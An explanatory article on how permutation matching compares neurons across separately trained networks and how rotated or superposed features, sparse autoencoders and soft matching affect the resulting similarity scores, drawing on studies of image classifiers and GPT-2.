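# What permutation matching between neural networks misses when features are rotated or superposed

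## Permutation matching and the assumption it makes about features

Permutation matching compares two neural networks that have the same architecture but were trained separately. It reorders the neurons of one network to match the other's as closely as possible. Engineers use it to merge networks by averaging their weights. Researchers also use it to study whether separate networks learn the same features. This second use assumes that each feature a network represents has its own neuron.

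Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activation vector, and a neuron (or unit) is one coordinate of that vector. A training run starts from random weights and goes through the training data in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Runs that differ only in their seed tend to end with nearly equal performance and very different weights. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski et al., 2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random weights, and their accuracies all fell between 58.65% and 58.84%. The four networks could have reached these similar accuracies by detecting the same things or different ones.

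### Why the order of neurons is arbitrary

A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x). Row i of W₁ holds the incoming weights of hidden neuron i, and column i of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. The function σ acts on each neuron separately and in the same way. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Now reorder the hidden neurons. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column, so PW₁ has the rows of W₁ in a new order and W₂Pᵀ has the columns of W₂ in the same new order. The new network computes

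W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The first step holds because σ treats all coordinates alike, so reordering them before or after applying it gives the same result. The second holds because PᵀP is the identity. The permutation moves each neuron together with its incoming and outgoing weights, and its bias if it has one, without changing the output for any input. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) credits this observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

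In a deeper network, the same argument applies to each hidden layer, so the numbers of equivalent versions multiply. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ of them for a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain stack of fully connected layers) with three layers of 512 neurons. Random initialization favours none of these versions, so a training run's seed arbitrarily determines which one it reaches.

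Unlike a permutation, a general rotation of the hidden layer gives different results depending on whether it is applied before or after the activation function. Applying ReLU to the vector (1, −1) and then rotating by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), while rotating first and then applying ReLU gives about (1.41, 0). Some activation functions allow a little more than reordering. For ReLU, Zhao and colleagues list multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For tanh, they list flipping the sign of both the incoming and outgoing weights. Arbitrary invertible changes of axes are allowed only if there is no nonlinearity.

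### Finding the best reordering

Li and colleagues based a test on this symmetry. They recorded how strongly each neuron responded to the ImageNet validation images, then computed the correlation C(i, j) between each neuron i in one network and each neuron j in the same layer of another. For a layer of h neurons, these correlations form an h × h table. The simplest way to match the neurons is to pair each one in the first network with its most correlated counterpart in the second, but then several neurons can be matched to the same one. The best one-to-one matching is the permutation π that maximizes the sum of C(i, π(i)) over all neurons i.

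This is a linear assignment problem, and standard algorithms find the exact optimum in polynomial time, without checking all h! orderings. Repeatedly matching the most correlated remaining pair can miss the optimum. Suppose neuron A1 correlates at 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 correlates at 0.85 with B1 and only 0.1 with B2. Matching A1 with B1 first leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0, whereas matching A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65.

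Ainsworth and colleagues arrive at the same problem from least squares. They put the two networks' activations on n inputs into matrices Z_A and Z_B, with one row per neuron, and find the permutation P that minimizes the squared distance between Z_A and PZ_B. Reordering the rows of Z_B doesn't change its overall size, so only the sum of dot products between paired rows depends on P. Minimizing the distance therefore means maximizing that sum, which is again a linear assignment problem, with the table Z_A Z_Bᵀ in place of the correlations. The two tables worked equally well in their experiments. Each layer's matching can be solved independently.

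One can also match neurons by their weights, without using data. Two first-layer neurons with the same incoming weights and biases compute the same thing, so one can pair neurons whose rows in W₁ are close. In deeper layers, a neuron's incoming weights are listed in the order of the previous layer's neurons, which also has to be chosen, so all the layers' permutations must be found together. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that this joint problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two weight matrices. They instead hold every layer's permutation fixed except one, solve for that one as an ordinary assignment problem, move to another layer, and repeat until nothing changes. This procedure takes seconds to a few minutes and doesn't guarantee a global optimum, but on their networks it did about as well as matching by activations.

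### Loss barriers and the permutation conjecture

The order of hidden neurons matters when the weights of two networks are averaged. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), with x₁ as the input to its first hidden neuron and x₂ as the input to its second. A copy with the two neurons swapped, along with their outgoing weights, computes the same function. If the two networks' weights are averaged position by position, both hidden neurons receive (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the outgoing weights, which are +1 and −1 in one network and −1 and +1 in the other, cancel to zero. The averaged network therefore outputs zero for every input.

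The loss barrier measures this kind of damage. It is the highest value of L((1−λ)Θ_A + λΘ_B) for λ between 0 and 1, minus the average of L(Θ_A) and L(Θ_B), where L is the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and Θ_A and Θ_B are the two networks' full sets of weights. When the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) introduced this condition for networks that start from the same initial weights and differ only in the randomness of training. Networks with different initial weights generally have a barrier between them.

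In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjecture that neuron order alone accounts for nearly all of that barrier. They propose that most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the standard training method) belong to a set whose members can be permuted so that no barrier remains between any two of them. They call the conjecture bold, and they state it formally only for networks above some minimum width, and only with high probability. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer at random initialization, before training. The remaining evidence is experimental, and the measured barriers vary considerably with width, depth and task.

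The restriction to SGD solutions matters. Ainsworth and colleagues construct weights, of a kind that SGD does not find, that no permutation can connect without a barrier. So the connectivity, where it occurs, comes from how networks are trained and not from their architecture.

Entezari and colleagues' formal conjecture assigns each network one permutation that should work against all the others. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that earlier experiments had shown only the weaker result that each pair of networks can be connected by some permutation, possibly a different one for each pair. This matters if the aim is to find features common to all runs. With pairwise matchings, a neuron in run A may match one in B, and that one may match a neuron in C, but the direct matching between A and C may pair A's neuron with a different one.

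The symmetry is a theorem about arbitrary weights, and the conjecture is a claim about the loss between trained networks, so neither concerns features by itself. Connecting them to features requires treating neurons as features, which the literature often does in passing. Ainsworth and colleagues motivate activation matching with the intuition that two models must learn similar features to do the same task, and they describe each row of the first weight matrix as a single feature. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) says most plainly that each neuron in a layer can be seen as implementing a particular feature, and that separate runs often realize essentially the same features and differ mainly by a permutation. On this view, the matching shows which feature in one network corresponds to which feature in the other.

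If two matched neurons respond almost identically across thousands of images, that is good evidence that they compute something similar. A poor match is much harder to interpret, because the second network could lack the feature or could represent it across many neurons.

### Features, the residual stream and sparse autoencoders

"Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. They also consider calling any function of the input a feature, but then a mixture of "cat" and "car" would count as much as "cat" does. Restricting the word to properties that people understand would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had discovered but no chemist yet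 understood. In practice, most work treats a feature as a property of the input that a network represents, and models it as a direction in activation space. If the features present in an input have values f₁, f₂ and so on, the activation vector is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The values may depend on the input in complicated ways, but the step from values to activations is linear. The general claim is usually called the linear representation hypothesis (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). A feature with its own neuron is the special case in which wᵢ has a single nonzero entry.

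A code is distributed, in the sense used here, when a single feature's direction involves many neurons. The word is also used more loosely. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, describes an old example where some neurons represent colours and others represent shapes, so a green square activates two neurons. Many people would call that code distributed because the object is spread over several neurons. Permutation matching would handle this network, since green and square each have their own neuron, but it has difficulty when a single feature such as green is spread over many neurons.

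In a transformer, the architecture behind language models, the axes of the residual stream carry even less meaning. The residual stream is a vector, one for each token of text, that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the initial embedding (the vector that stands for the token at the start) and the outputs of all earlier layers. No nonlinearity acts on the stream itself, so one can rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behavior (details such as normalization layers complicate this somewhat). A basis is called privileged if the architecture or training treats its axes differently from a random rotation of them. MLP neurons have a privileged basis because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.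 On this account the residual stream has none, and there is no obvious reason for a feature to lie along one of its axes. The stream also has few dimensions for the number of neurons that write to it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model about a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has.

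When features do not lie along axes, the most common tool for finding their directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on another network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a usually longer list of nonnegative numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds x as a bias plus the sum of fᵢdᵢ, where fᵢ is the i-th number on the list and dᵢ is a learned direction. Training penalizes the squared reconstruction error and the sum of the numbers, and the second penalty keeps the list sparse. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer, with lists from 512 to 131,072 entries long. Each learned direction, together with its activation, is called a dictionary feature. It is an estimate and may not match anything the network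 uses. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Two ways for features to leave the neuron axes

Features can fail to line up with neurons for different reasons, one of which is rotation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), so each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). With feature values f₁ and f₂, the first neuron now carries 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and the second 0.71(f₁ + f₂). Both neurons respond to both features, so someone inspecting them one at a time would find each of them confusing.

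The rotation loses no information. The two directions are still at right angles, and f₁ is 0.71 times the sum of the two neurons, while f₂ is 0.71 times the second minus the first. Shi and colleagues use this case to distinguish mixed neurons from overlapping features, and Olah calls it a trivial sense of "distributed" because the geometry has not changed. But the rotation matters for permutation matching, which can try only two orderings of the neurons when comparing the rotated layer with the original, and neither undoes the rotation. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would align the features exactly.

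The other case is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. If a layer with two neurons represents three features, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so some must overlap. The most even arrangement puts the three directions 120 degrees apart, which makes the inner product of any two −½. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the reading is exact. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, each reads as only ½ because the other subtracts ½ from it. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions sum to zero, so the layer's activations are the same as when no feature is present, and no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

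Rotation does not change this interference, because it turns all three directions together and preserves the angles between them. No other arrangement of three unit directions in a plane can remove it either, because their squared inner products, summed over both orders of each pair, total at least 1.5, which is the total for the 120-degree layout. The arrangement is worthwhile when features are sparse, because features that are rarely present together rarely interfere. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

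A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, without any superposition. The 45-degree example shows one way this can happen, and Bricken and colleagues describe another. In their example, a single neuron can only be on or off, and there are four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The lowest achievable loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires only for the first feature, and about 0.7 if it fires for the first two. Training therefore favours a neuron that combines two features, although nothing is in superposition and no decoder could separate the two. Establishing superposition requires counting the features or measuring the angles between their directions, and in a trained network neither the number nor the angles are known in advance.

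When permutation matching leaves many neurons in two training runs without a good match, the runs may have learned different features, or they may have learned the same features along directions that no reordering of neurons can align. Li and colleagues noted in 2015 that imperfect matches might arise because one network's representation is a rotated version of the other's.

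## How mixing features across neurons lowers a matching score

Two networks can represent the same features and still score poorly under permutation matching if their neurons mix those features differently. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) derive how the score depends on this mixing and test whether sparse autoencoders can restore the score.

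### The score depends only on the mixing weights

Let Z be a table of feature values with one row for each of M inputs and one column for each of F features. Two networks with N neurons each mix these features linearly:

Y_a = ZA_a and Y_b = ZA_b.

Y_a and Y_b hold the networks' activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The mixing matrices A_a and A_b have F rows and N columns. Row k of A_a is the direction of feature k in the first network's activation space, and column i lists how strongly each feature contributes to neuron i. Both networks represent the features in Z and differ only in their mixing matrices.

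The derivation assumes whitened features, meaning that they have zero mean, equal variance and no correlation with one another. After rescaling, ZᵀZ is the identity matrix. If every column of A_a and A_b has length 1, the correlation between two neurons is the dot product of their activation columns, and the full table of correlations is

G = Y_aᵀY_b = A_aᵀZᵀZA_b = A_aᵀA_b.

The feature values cancel out. Entry G(i, j) is the dot product of column i of A_a and column j of A_b, so it measures how similarly the two neurons mix the features. The permutation score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching π:

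score = (1/N) max_π Σᵢ G(i, π(i)).

This is the same linear assignment problem as before, with mixing weights in place of measured correlations. A score of 1 requires every matched entry of G to be 1, and two columns of length 1 have a dot product of 1 only if they are identical. The two mixing matrices must then have the same columns, though possibly in a different order. Longon and colleagues also allow sign flips, which is correct only if the matching uses absolute correlations, because a flipped column gives a correlation of −1.

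### How far the score falls

Suppose each neuron in the first network carries one feature, and a neuron in the second mixes three features equally. The second neuron's column of A_b has three entries of 1/√3 and zeros elsewhere, so its correlation with a neuron carrying any of the three is 1/√3, or about 0.58. If every neuron in the second network mixes n features equally, no matching can score above 1/√n. The 45-degree rotation of two neurons is the case n = 2, with a score of 0.71.

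Mixing features in both networks can lower the score further. For example, two networks might each represent the same six features with three neurons. The first network's neurons carry features (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6) in equal parts, and the second's carry (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 1). Neurons that share one feature have a correlation of 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 0.5. No neuron shares more than one feature with a neuron in the other network, so the best score is 0.5. Each neuron has two equally good partners, and two different matchings reach this score.

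The low score here partly reflects a real difference between the networks. Both respond to the same six features, but they make different distinctions available to later layers. In the first network, features 1 and 2 lie along the same neuron's axis, so the activations don't show which one is present. The second network's activations distinguish 1 from 2, but not 2 from 3.

A rotation, by contrast, lowers the score without losing any information. Suppose each of the first network's d neurons represents one feature, and the second network's activations are the first's multiplied by a rotation matrix whose entries are all ±1/√d. Such matrices exist whenever d is a power of two. Every neuron in one network then has an absolute correlation of 1/√d with every neuron in the other, so all d! matchings get the same score. For d = 512 that score is 0.044, even though a single matrix multiplication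 converts one network's activations exactly into the other's.

### The level expected by chance

A flat rotation scores even lower than a random one. Individual entries of a large random orthogonal matrix are approximately Gaussian, a known result restated in *Total variation approximation of random orthogonal matrices by Gaussian matrices* (2017). Their standard deviation is 1/√d because the squares of the d entries in a row sum to 1. The largest of d Gaussian values is typically about √(2 ln d) standard deviations above the mean, so a neuron's best match has a correlation of about √(2 ln d / d).

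Requiring one-to-one matches makes little difference in large layers. *Maxima and near-maxima of a Gaussian random assignment field* (Mordant and Segers, 2020) studies the best assignment on a d × d table of independent standard Gaussian values, and its main theorem implies that the average matched value also grows like √(2 ln d). For d = 512, this formula gives a chance score of 0.16, while the paper's upper bound for tables of finite size gives 0.14. Both figures are estimates because the entries of a rotation matrix are not independent. *How many entries of a typical orthogonal matrix can be approximated* shows that a block of the matrix behaves like independent Gaussian values only if its sides are small compared with √d.

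The flat rotation's score of 0.044 is less than a third of either figure. It is the lowest possible score, because no rotation of d axes scores below 1/√d when the matching uses absolute correlations.

"Chance" here means the same features on randomly chosen axes. Two networks with unrelated features would usually score lower, because their neurons would correlate only through sampling noise. With 512 neurons and 50,000 inputs, their best matches would average about 0.016. A score near the random-rotation level is evidence that the neurons' axes do not correspond, but it does not show whether the features do.

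Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, gradually rotated one network's activations, from no rotation to a full random one, and recomputed the matching score at each step. If the neuron axes were arbitrary, rotation would not change the score. In image classifiers trained from different seeds, the score fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers. It also fell with rotation when they compared networks with different architectures or training datasets.

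Measuring the baseline is safer than calculating it, because real activations are far from white. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared a small language model, Pythia-160M, with 12 others on 627 sentences. When they paired each coordinate with its most correlated counterpart in the other model, the correlations averaged 0.27, and they still averaged 0.25 after a full random rotation. The formula gives only 0.13 for Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, even for models with identical features. This is probably because a few directions carry much of the variance, and a random rotation spreads them over all the axes.

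### What the assumptions leave out

Without whitening, the score depends on the features' variances and correlations as well as on the mixing. In the example of a neuron that mixes three features, if the features correlate with one another at 0.5, the mixed neuron's correlation with a single-feature neuron rises from 0.58 to 0.82, although the mixing has not changed. Unequal variances can also hide mixing. If the three features are uncorrelated but one has ten times the variance of each of the others, the mixed neuron correlates at 0.91 with that feature's neuron and at only 0.29 with the other two. A high matching score is therefore weak evidence that a neuron carries a single feature.

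Linearity fails wherever an activation function acts on the neurons. Suppose two neurons carry the same Gaussian feature with opposite signs. Their correlation is −1 before ReLU and about −0.47 after it, so the mixing weights alone no longer determine G. Putting features on arbitrary axes also works less well with ReLU, so a random rotation probably exaggerates how differently two hidden layers mix their features. The derivation gives no reason to expect two trained networks to mix features differently, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that networks might converge on similar arrangements.

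The assumption of fully shared features matters most when ranking pairs of networks. Two networks that share half their features score 0.5 if each feature has its own neuron, while two that share all their features score at most 0.33 if one of them mixes nine features equally in each neuron. In simulations, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, also found that pairs sharing fewer features can score higher on centered kernel alignment (CKA), another similarity score. Superposition lowers CKA just as it lowers linear regression scores.

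### When sparse recovery restores the match

When there are more features than neurons, infinitely many feature vectors z produce the same activation vector zA. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies when it is still possible to find the right z because most of its entries are zero. Longon and colleagues show that if a method recovers the features exactly in both networks, the recovered features match with a score of 1.

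The first condition is sparsity: on any input, at most K of the F features may be nonzero. The second is the restricted isometry property, which requires the mixing to nearly preserve the length of every sparse feature vector. *A Note on Guaranteed Sparse Recovery via ℓ1-Minimization* defines the restricted isometry constant δ_k as the smallest δ for which

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖zA‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

holds for every z with at most k nonzero entries.

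Preserving lengths matters because it keeps different feature vectors from producing the same activations. Two different vectors with K nonzero entries each have a difference with at most 2K nonzero entries, and the mixing cannot shrink that difference to zero if δ_2K is below 1. The network that carries features in the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6) fails this condition even for K = 1. A vector with +1 for feature 1 and −1 for feature 2 produces no activation, so δ₂ is 1.

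Uniqueness alone doesn't give a fast way to find z, since checking every possible set of K features takes too long. A smaller δ guarantees that ℓ1 minimization will find z. Of all the feature vectors that fit the activations, this method picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Longon and colleagues require δ to be below √2 − 1, about 0.41, for vectors with K nonzero entries, but the theorem behind that bound, by Emmanuel Candès, requires this for vectors with 2K. Cai, Wang and Xu, in *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants*, construct a case with δ_K = (K − 1)/(2K − 1) in which some K-sparse vectors are impossible to recover. For K = 2 that is 1/3, which is below the bound that Longon and colleagues state, so their condition doesn't guarantee recovery. Cai and colleagues prove that δ_K below 0.307 is enough.

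Many mixing matrices meet such conditions. Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues (2008) prove that random ones do in *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices*. According to Liu and colleagues, the number of neurons needed is of order K ln(F/K), where K is the number of active features and F is the total number of features. It therefore grows roughly in proportion to K and only logarithmically with F. However, a trained network's mixing matrix is not random, and nobody knows it in advance.

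We therefore have to learn the mixing matrix and the feature values together. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) shows that, given enough samples, sparse data typically determine both, up to the order and scale of the features. The unknown order doesn't harm the matching, because the permutation accounts for it. Nor does the unknown scale, because rescaling a feature leaves its correlations unchanged, except that a negative factor flips their sign.

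Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) only approximate this procedure. Exact recovery solves a new minimization problem for every activation vector, while an SAE's encoder computes its answer in one pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy the "amortization gap". O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the standard encoder has such a gap even when compressed sensing guarantees exact recovery.

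The earlier example of three features at 120 degrees shows how the gap arises. When features 1 and 2 are both present, reading along the three directions gives only half their strength, but ℓ1 minimization recovers both exactly if feature values cannot be negative. Changing the encoder's weights doesn't help. To read feature 1 correctly both alone and with either of the others, its encoder weights must give zero along the directions of features 2 and 3. Those two directions span the whole plane, so the weights would all have to be zero.

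### Soft matching and the toy networks

Two SAEs may have different numbers of working entries, which rules out strict one-to-one matching. Longon and colleagues therefore use soft matching, which Khosla and Williams introduced for networks of different sizes. It replaces the permutation with a table P of nonnegative weights, whose N_a rows each sum to 1/N_a and whose N_b columns each sum to 1/N_b. The score is the largest possible value of Σ P(i, j)C(i, j), where C(i, j) is the correlation between neurons i and j. When the networks are the same size, some permutation always achieves this maximum, so the score equals the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching.

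Semi-matching, the simpler method that lets several neurons share a counterpart, favours large networks. Khosla and Williams give an example with two uncorrelated three-neuron networks and a six-neuron network that contains copies of all six neurons. Each small network has a semi-matching score of 1 with the large one, while soft matching gives 0.5. However, soft matching does not unmix features, because it averages correlations between individual neurons and never adds neurons together. Two neurons rotated by 45 degrees still score 0.71.

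The toy networks in Longon and colleagues' experiments compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 hidden neurons and are trained to reconstruct them. Each feature is zero 90% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss weights errors on some features more heavily than others, which favors dropping the less important features when the network is small. The hidden neurons have a ReLU, so the linear derivation does not apply exactly to these networks.

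For each size, the researchers trained two networks from different seeds and inspected their weights. The two networks arranged their shared features differently, and almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. The researchers then trained an SAE with 64 entries on each network's activations and compared the entries instead of the neurons. As a control, they replaced one SAE with a randomly initialized one of the same design, to check for gains due only to the larger number of entries and their sparsity.

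For networks with 16 and 32 neurons, matching SAE entries instead of neurons raised the soft-matching score sharply. Both 32-neuron networks represented nearly all 64 features, and their score approached 1. This is good evidence that mixing features across neurons lowers the score, since the true features were known and the SAEs recovered much of the correspondence that matching neurons had missed.

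With 8 neurons, the score fell, and Longon and colleagues suspect this was because the two networks had too few features in common. That would fit the theory, because two perfect dictionaries of equal size can score no higher than the fraction of whitened features they share. Compressed sensing suggests a second reason. About K = 6.4 of the F = 64 features are active at a time, so the rough threshold for exact recovery, K ln(F/K), is about 15 neurons. If that threshold applies, 8 neurons are too few to recover all the features exactly, 16 are borderline and 32 are enough. Even in the 8-neuron networks, the SAE entries matched the true features better than the neurons did.

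### Image networks and brain recordings

Longon and colleagues repeated the comparison on two ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For each architecture, they trained two networks from different seeds and compared them at an intermediate layer and a deep layer, using 50,000 images. In the vision transformer, SAE entries matched better than neurons at both depths, and the gain was larger in the deep layer. In ResNet50, SAE entries matched better in the deep layer but worse in the intermediate one.

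The researchers explain this by suggesting that deeper layers represent more complex and sparser features, which are more likely to be in superposition, while simpler features may already have their own neurons. In that case an SAE has little to separate and adds errors. This is plausible, but they did not measure superposition in these networks independently. An SAE can also undo a plain rotation, so a higher soft-matching score is not evidence that a layer holds more features than it has neurons.

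Linear regression is more informative on this point, because it can undo any rotation without an SAE. Longon and colleagues used it to predict one network's neurons from either the neurons or the SAE entries of the other. The SAE entries generally predicted better in both the toy and the image networks, as one would expect if superposition hides features from a linear readout. But predicting SAE entries from SAE entries worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons, except in the 32-neuron toy networks. The researchers suggest that errors from the two SAEs add up.

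Longon and colleagues also predicted activity in the high-level ventral stream, a brain region involved in recognizing objects, using fMRI recordings from four people who had each seen 10,000 natural images three times. In one participant, replacing neurons with SAE entries improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer, and the other three showed similar patterns. No brain data went into training the SAEs, so the improvement does not come from fitting them to the recordings. Superposition is only one possible explanation, since the true features of these image networks are unknown. Longon and colleagues concede that the SAEs may be constructing new representations instead of separating existing ones.

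## How many neurons match one to one between training runs

The measured share of neurons that match between training runs varies widely. In the first layer of one image classifier, 83% of neurons could be matched to a neuron from another run with a correlation above 0.5. In a medium-sized GPT-2 language model, only about 1% met a stricter criterion. The gap is due partly to differences between the networks and partly to what each study counted as a match.

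### Neuron by neuron in image classifiers

Li and colleagues compared networks modelled on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers. In these layers, a neuron means a channel, which is one filter applied at every position in the image. For each layer, the table shows how many of the first network's neurons had no counterpart in the second with a correlation above 0.5. The last three columns give the error of a linear map between the two networks.

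| Layer | Neurons | No match above 0.5 | Map error, no penalty | Map error, mild penalty | Map error, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.477 |

In the first layer, the best correlations ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that networks share a core of features, while some rarer features appear in one network but not another. But they did not compare the networks with a rotated baseline. For 96 uncorrelated neurons, the formula in the previous section gives a best match of about 0.31 after a random rotation, so the worst-matched neurons may represent shared features along different axes. The choice of measure made little difference. Seven of the eight best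 first-layer pairs stayed the same under mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear dependence.

Li and colleagues used a linear map to test for features spread over several neurons. The map predicts each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes most of them to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons predicted each target neuron with an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons gave an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 without the penalty. They therefore described these layers as a mix of a local code, with one neuron per feature, and a slightly distributed one.

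This description fits the first layer better than the second. Under the strongest penalty, the map should predict almost nothing, and its error was close to 0.5 in every layer. Relative to that baseline, the unpenalized map explains about two-thirds of the variance in the first layer but only a quarter in the second. Most of the variance in the second layer's neurons therefore can't be predicted linearly from the other network, whether from one neuron or many.

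The high errors in layers 3 to 5 are weak evidence that those layers differ. A map trained without a penalty can reproduce any penalized map, so once fully trained it should fit its training data at least as well. Yet a mild penalty lowered the error in all five layers, which suggests that the unpenalized maps had either not finished training or overfitted. Li and colleagues stopped training after 4,500 steps and wrote that they did not fully understand the poor results.

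Some neurons lack a partner only because the two networks use different numbers of neurons for the same thing. Clustering second-layer neurons by correlation produced one cluster with four neurons from the first network and three from the second, all responding to green objects. A one-to-one matching has to pair one of the four with an unrelated neuron. Most well-matched neurons were paired with the neuron they correlated with most in the other network, but when they weren't, their assigned partner was often much less correlated.

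### Matching groups of neurons

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced these separate techniques with a single definition. Let z_x be the list of neuron x's activations over all inputs. A group X in one network matches a group Y in the other if every neuron in X satisfies

dist(z_x, span(z_Y)) ≤ ε‖z_x‖,

and every neuron in Y satisfies the same condition with the groups exchanged. In words, each neuron must be a weighted sum of the other group's neurons, up to an error of at most ε times its own length. If ε is zero, the two groups span the same subspace, and the next layer can compute the same weighted sums from either.

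The union of two matches is also a match, so there is a single largest one. To find it, the algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers and repeatedly deletes any neuron that the remaining neurons in the other layer cannot rebuild, until there are none left to delete. The similarity score is the share of neurons that remain. A "simple match" is one that is not a union of smaller matches. If two layers are identical except that two neurons in one are rotated by 45 degrees, the score is 1, but those two neurons form a simple match of two against two that contains no one-to-one match. The method can therefore distinguish a rotation within a small group from a real difference.

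Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds for each of several convolutional architectures, mostly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and averaged the score over all pairs of networks. The score was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in the deeper networks. Layers near the input and output scored higher but still contained few small simple matches. The researchers thought layers near the input were similar because they have low dimension, and layers near the output because two accurate classifiers must give nearly the same answers.

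The criterion is much stricter than a correlation of 0.5. For a pair of single neurons, it requires the cosine between their activation lists to be at least √(1−ε²), which is 0.87 even with ε as large as 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an ε of 0.87. The score also gives no partial credit, and each deletion leaves fewer neurons from which to rebuild the rest, so a few poorly matched neurons can cause many others to be deleted. Superposition can also stop one layer from linearly rebuilding another even when they share features. The near-zero scores are good evidence that these layers do not span nearly the same subspaces, but they do not show whether the layers represent the same features. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the networks differ or the measure is a bad one.

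### Hidden-layer neurons in GPT-2

For language models, the standard measurement comes from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They took GPT-2 models of two sizes, five of each size trained from different seeds, and recorded the MLP neurons' activations on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in any layer of each of the other four models of the same size. Several neurons could have the same match.

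As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues repeat the search for matching neurons after multiplying each layer's activations by a random Gaussian matrix, which is approximately a rotation. A neuron's "excess correlation" is its best correlation minus its best correlation with the rotated neurons, averaged over the four other models. They call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they note that no principled threshold exists. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in a small model and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a language model from another family.

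Subtracting the baseline makes this test demanding. A neuron with a baseline of 0.2 needs a raw correlation above 0.7. Because correlations cannot exceed 1, a neuron with a baseline above 0.5 can never qualify, even if the other model contains an exact copy of it.

A neuron's best correlation varied little between models. The gap between its highest and lowest values across the four models averaged 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for universal ones. A neuron that recurs in one other run therefore usually recurs in all of them, which the pairwise matchings in most other studies cannot show. The best counterparts also tended to be at a similar depth.

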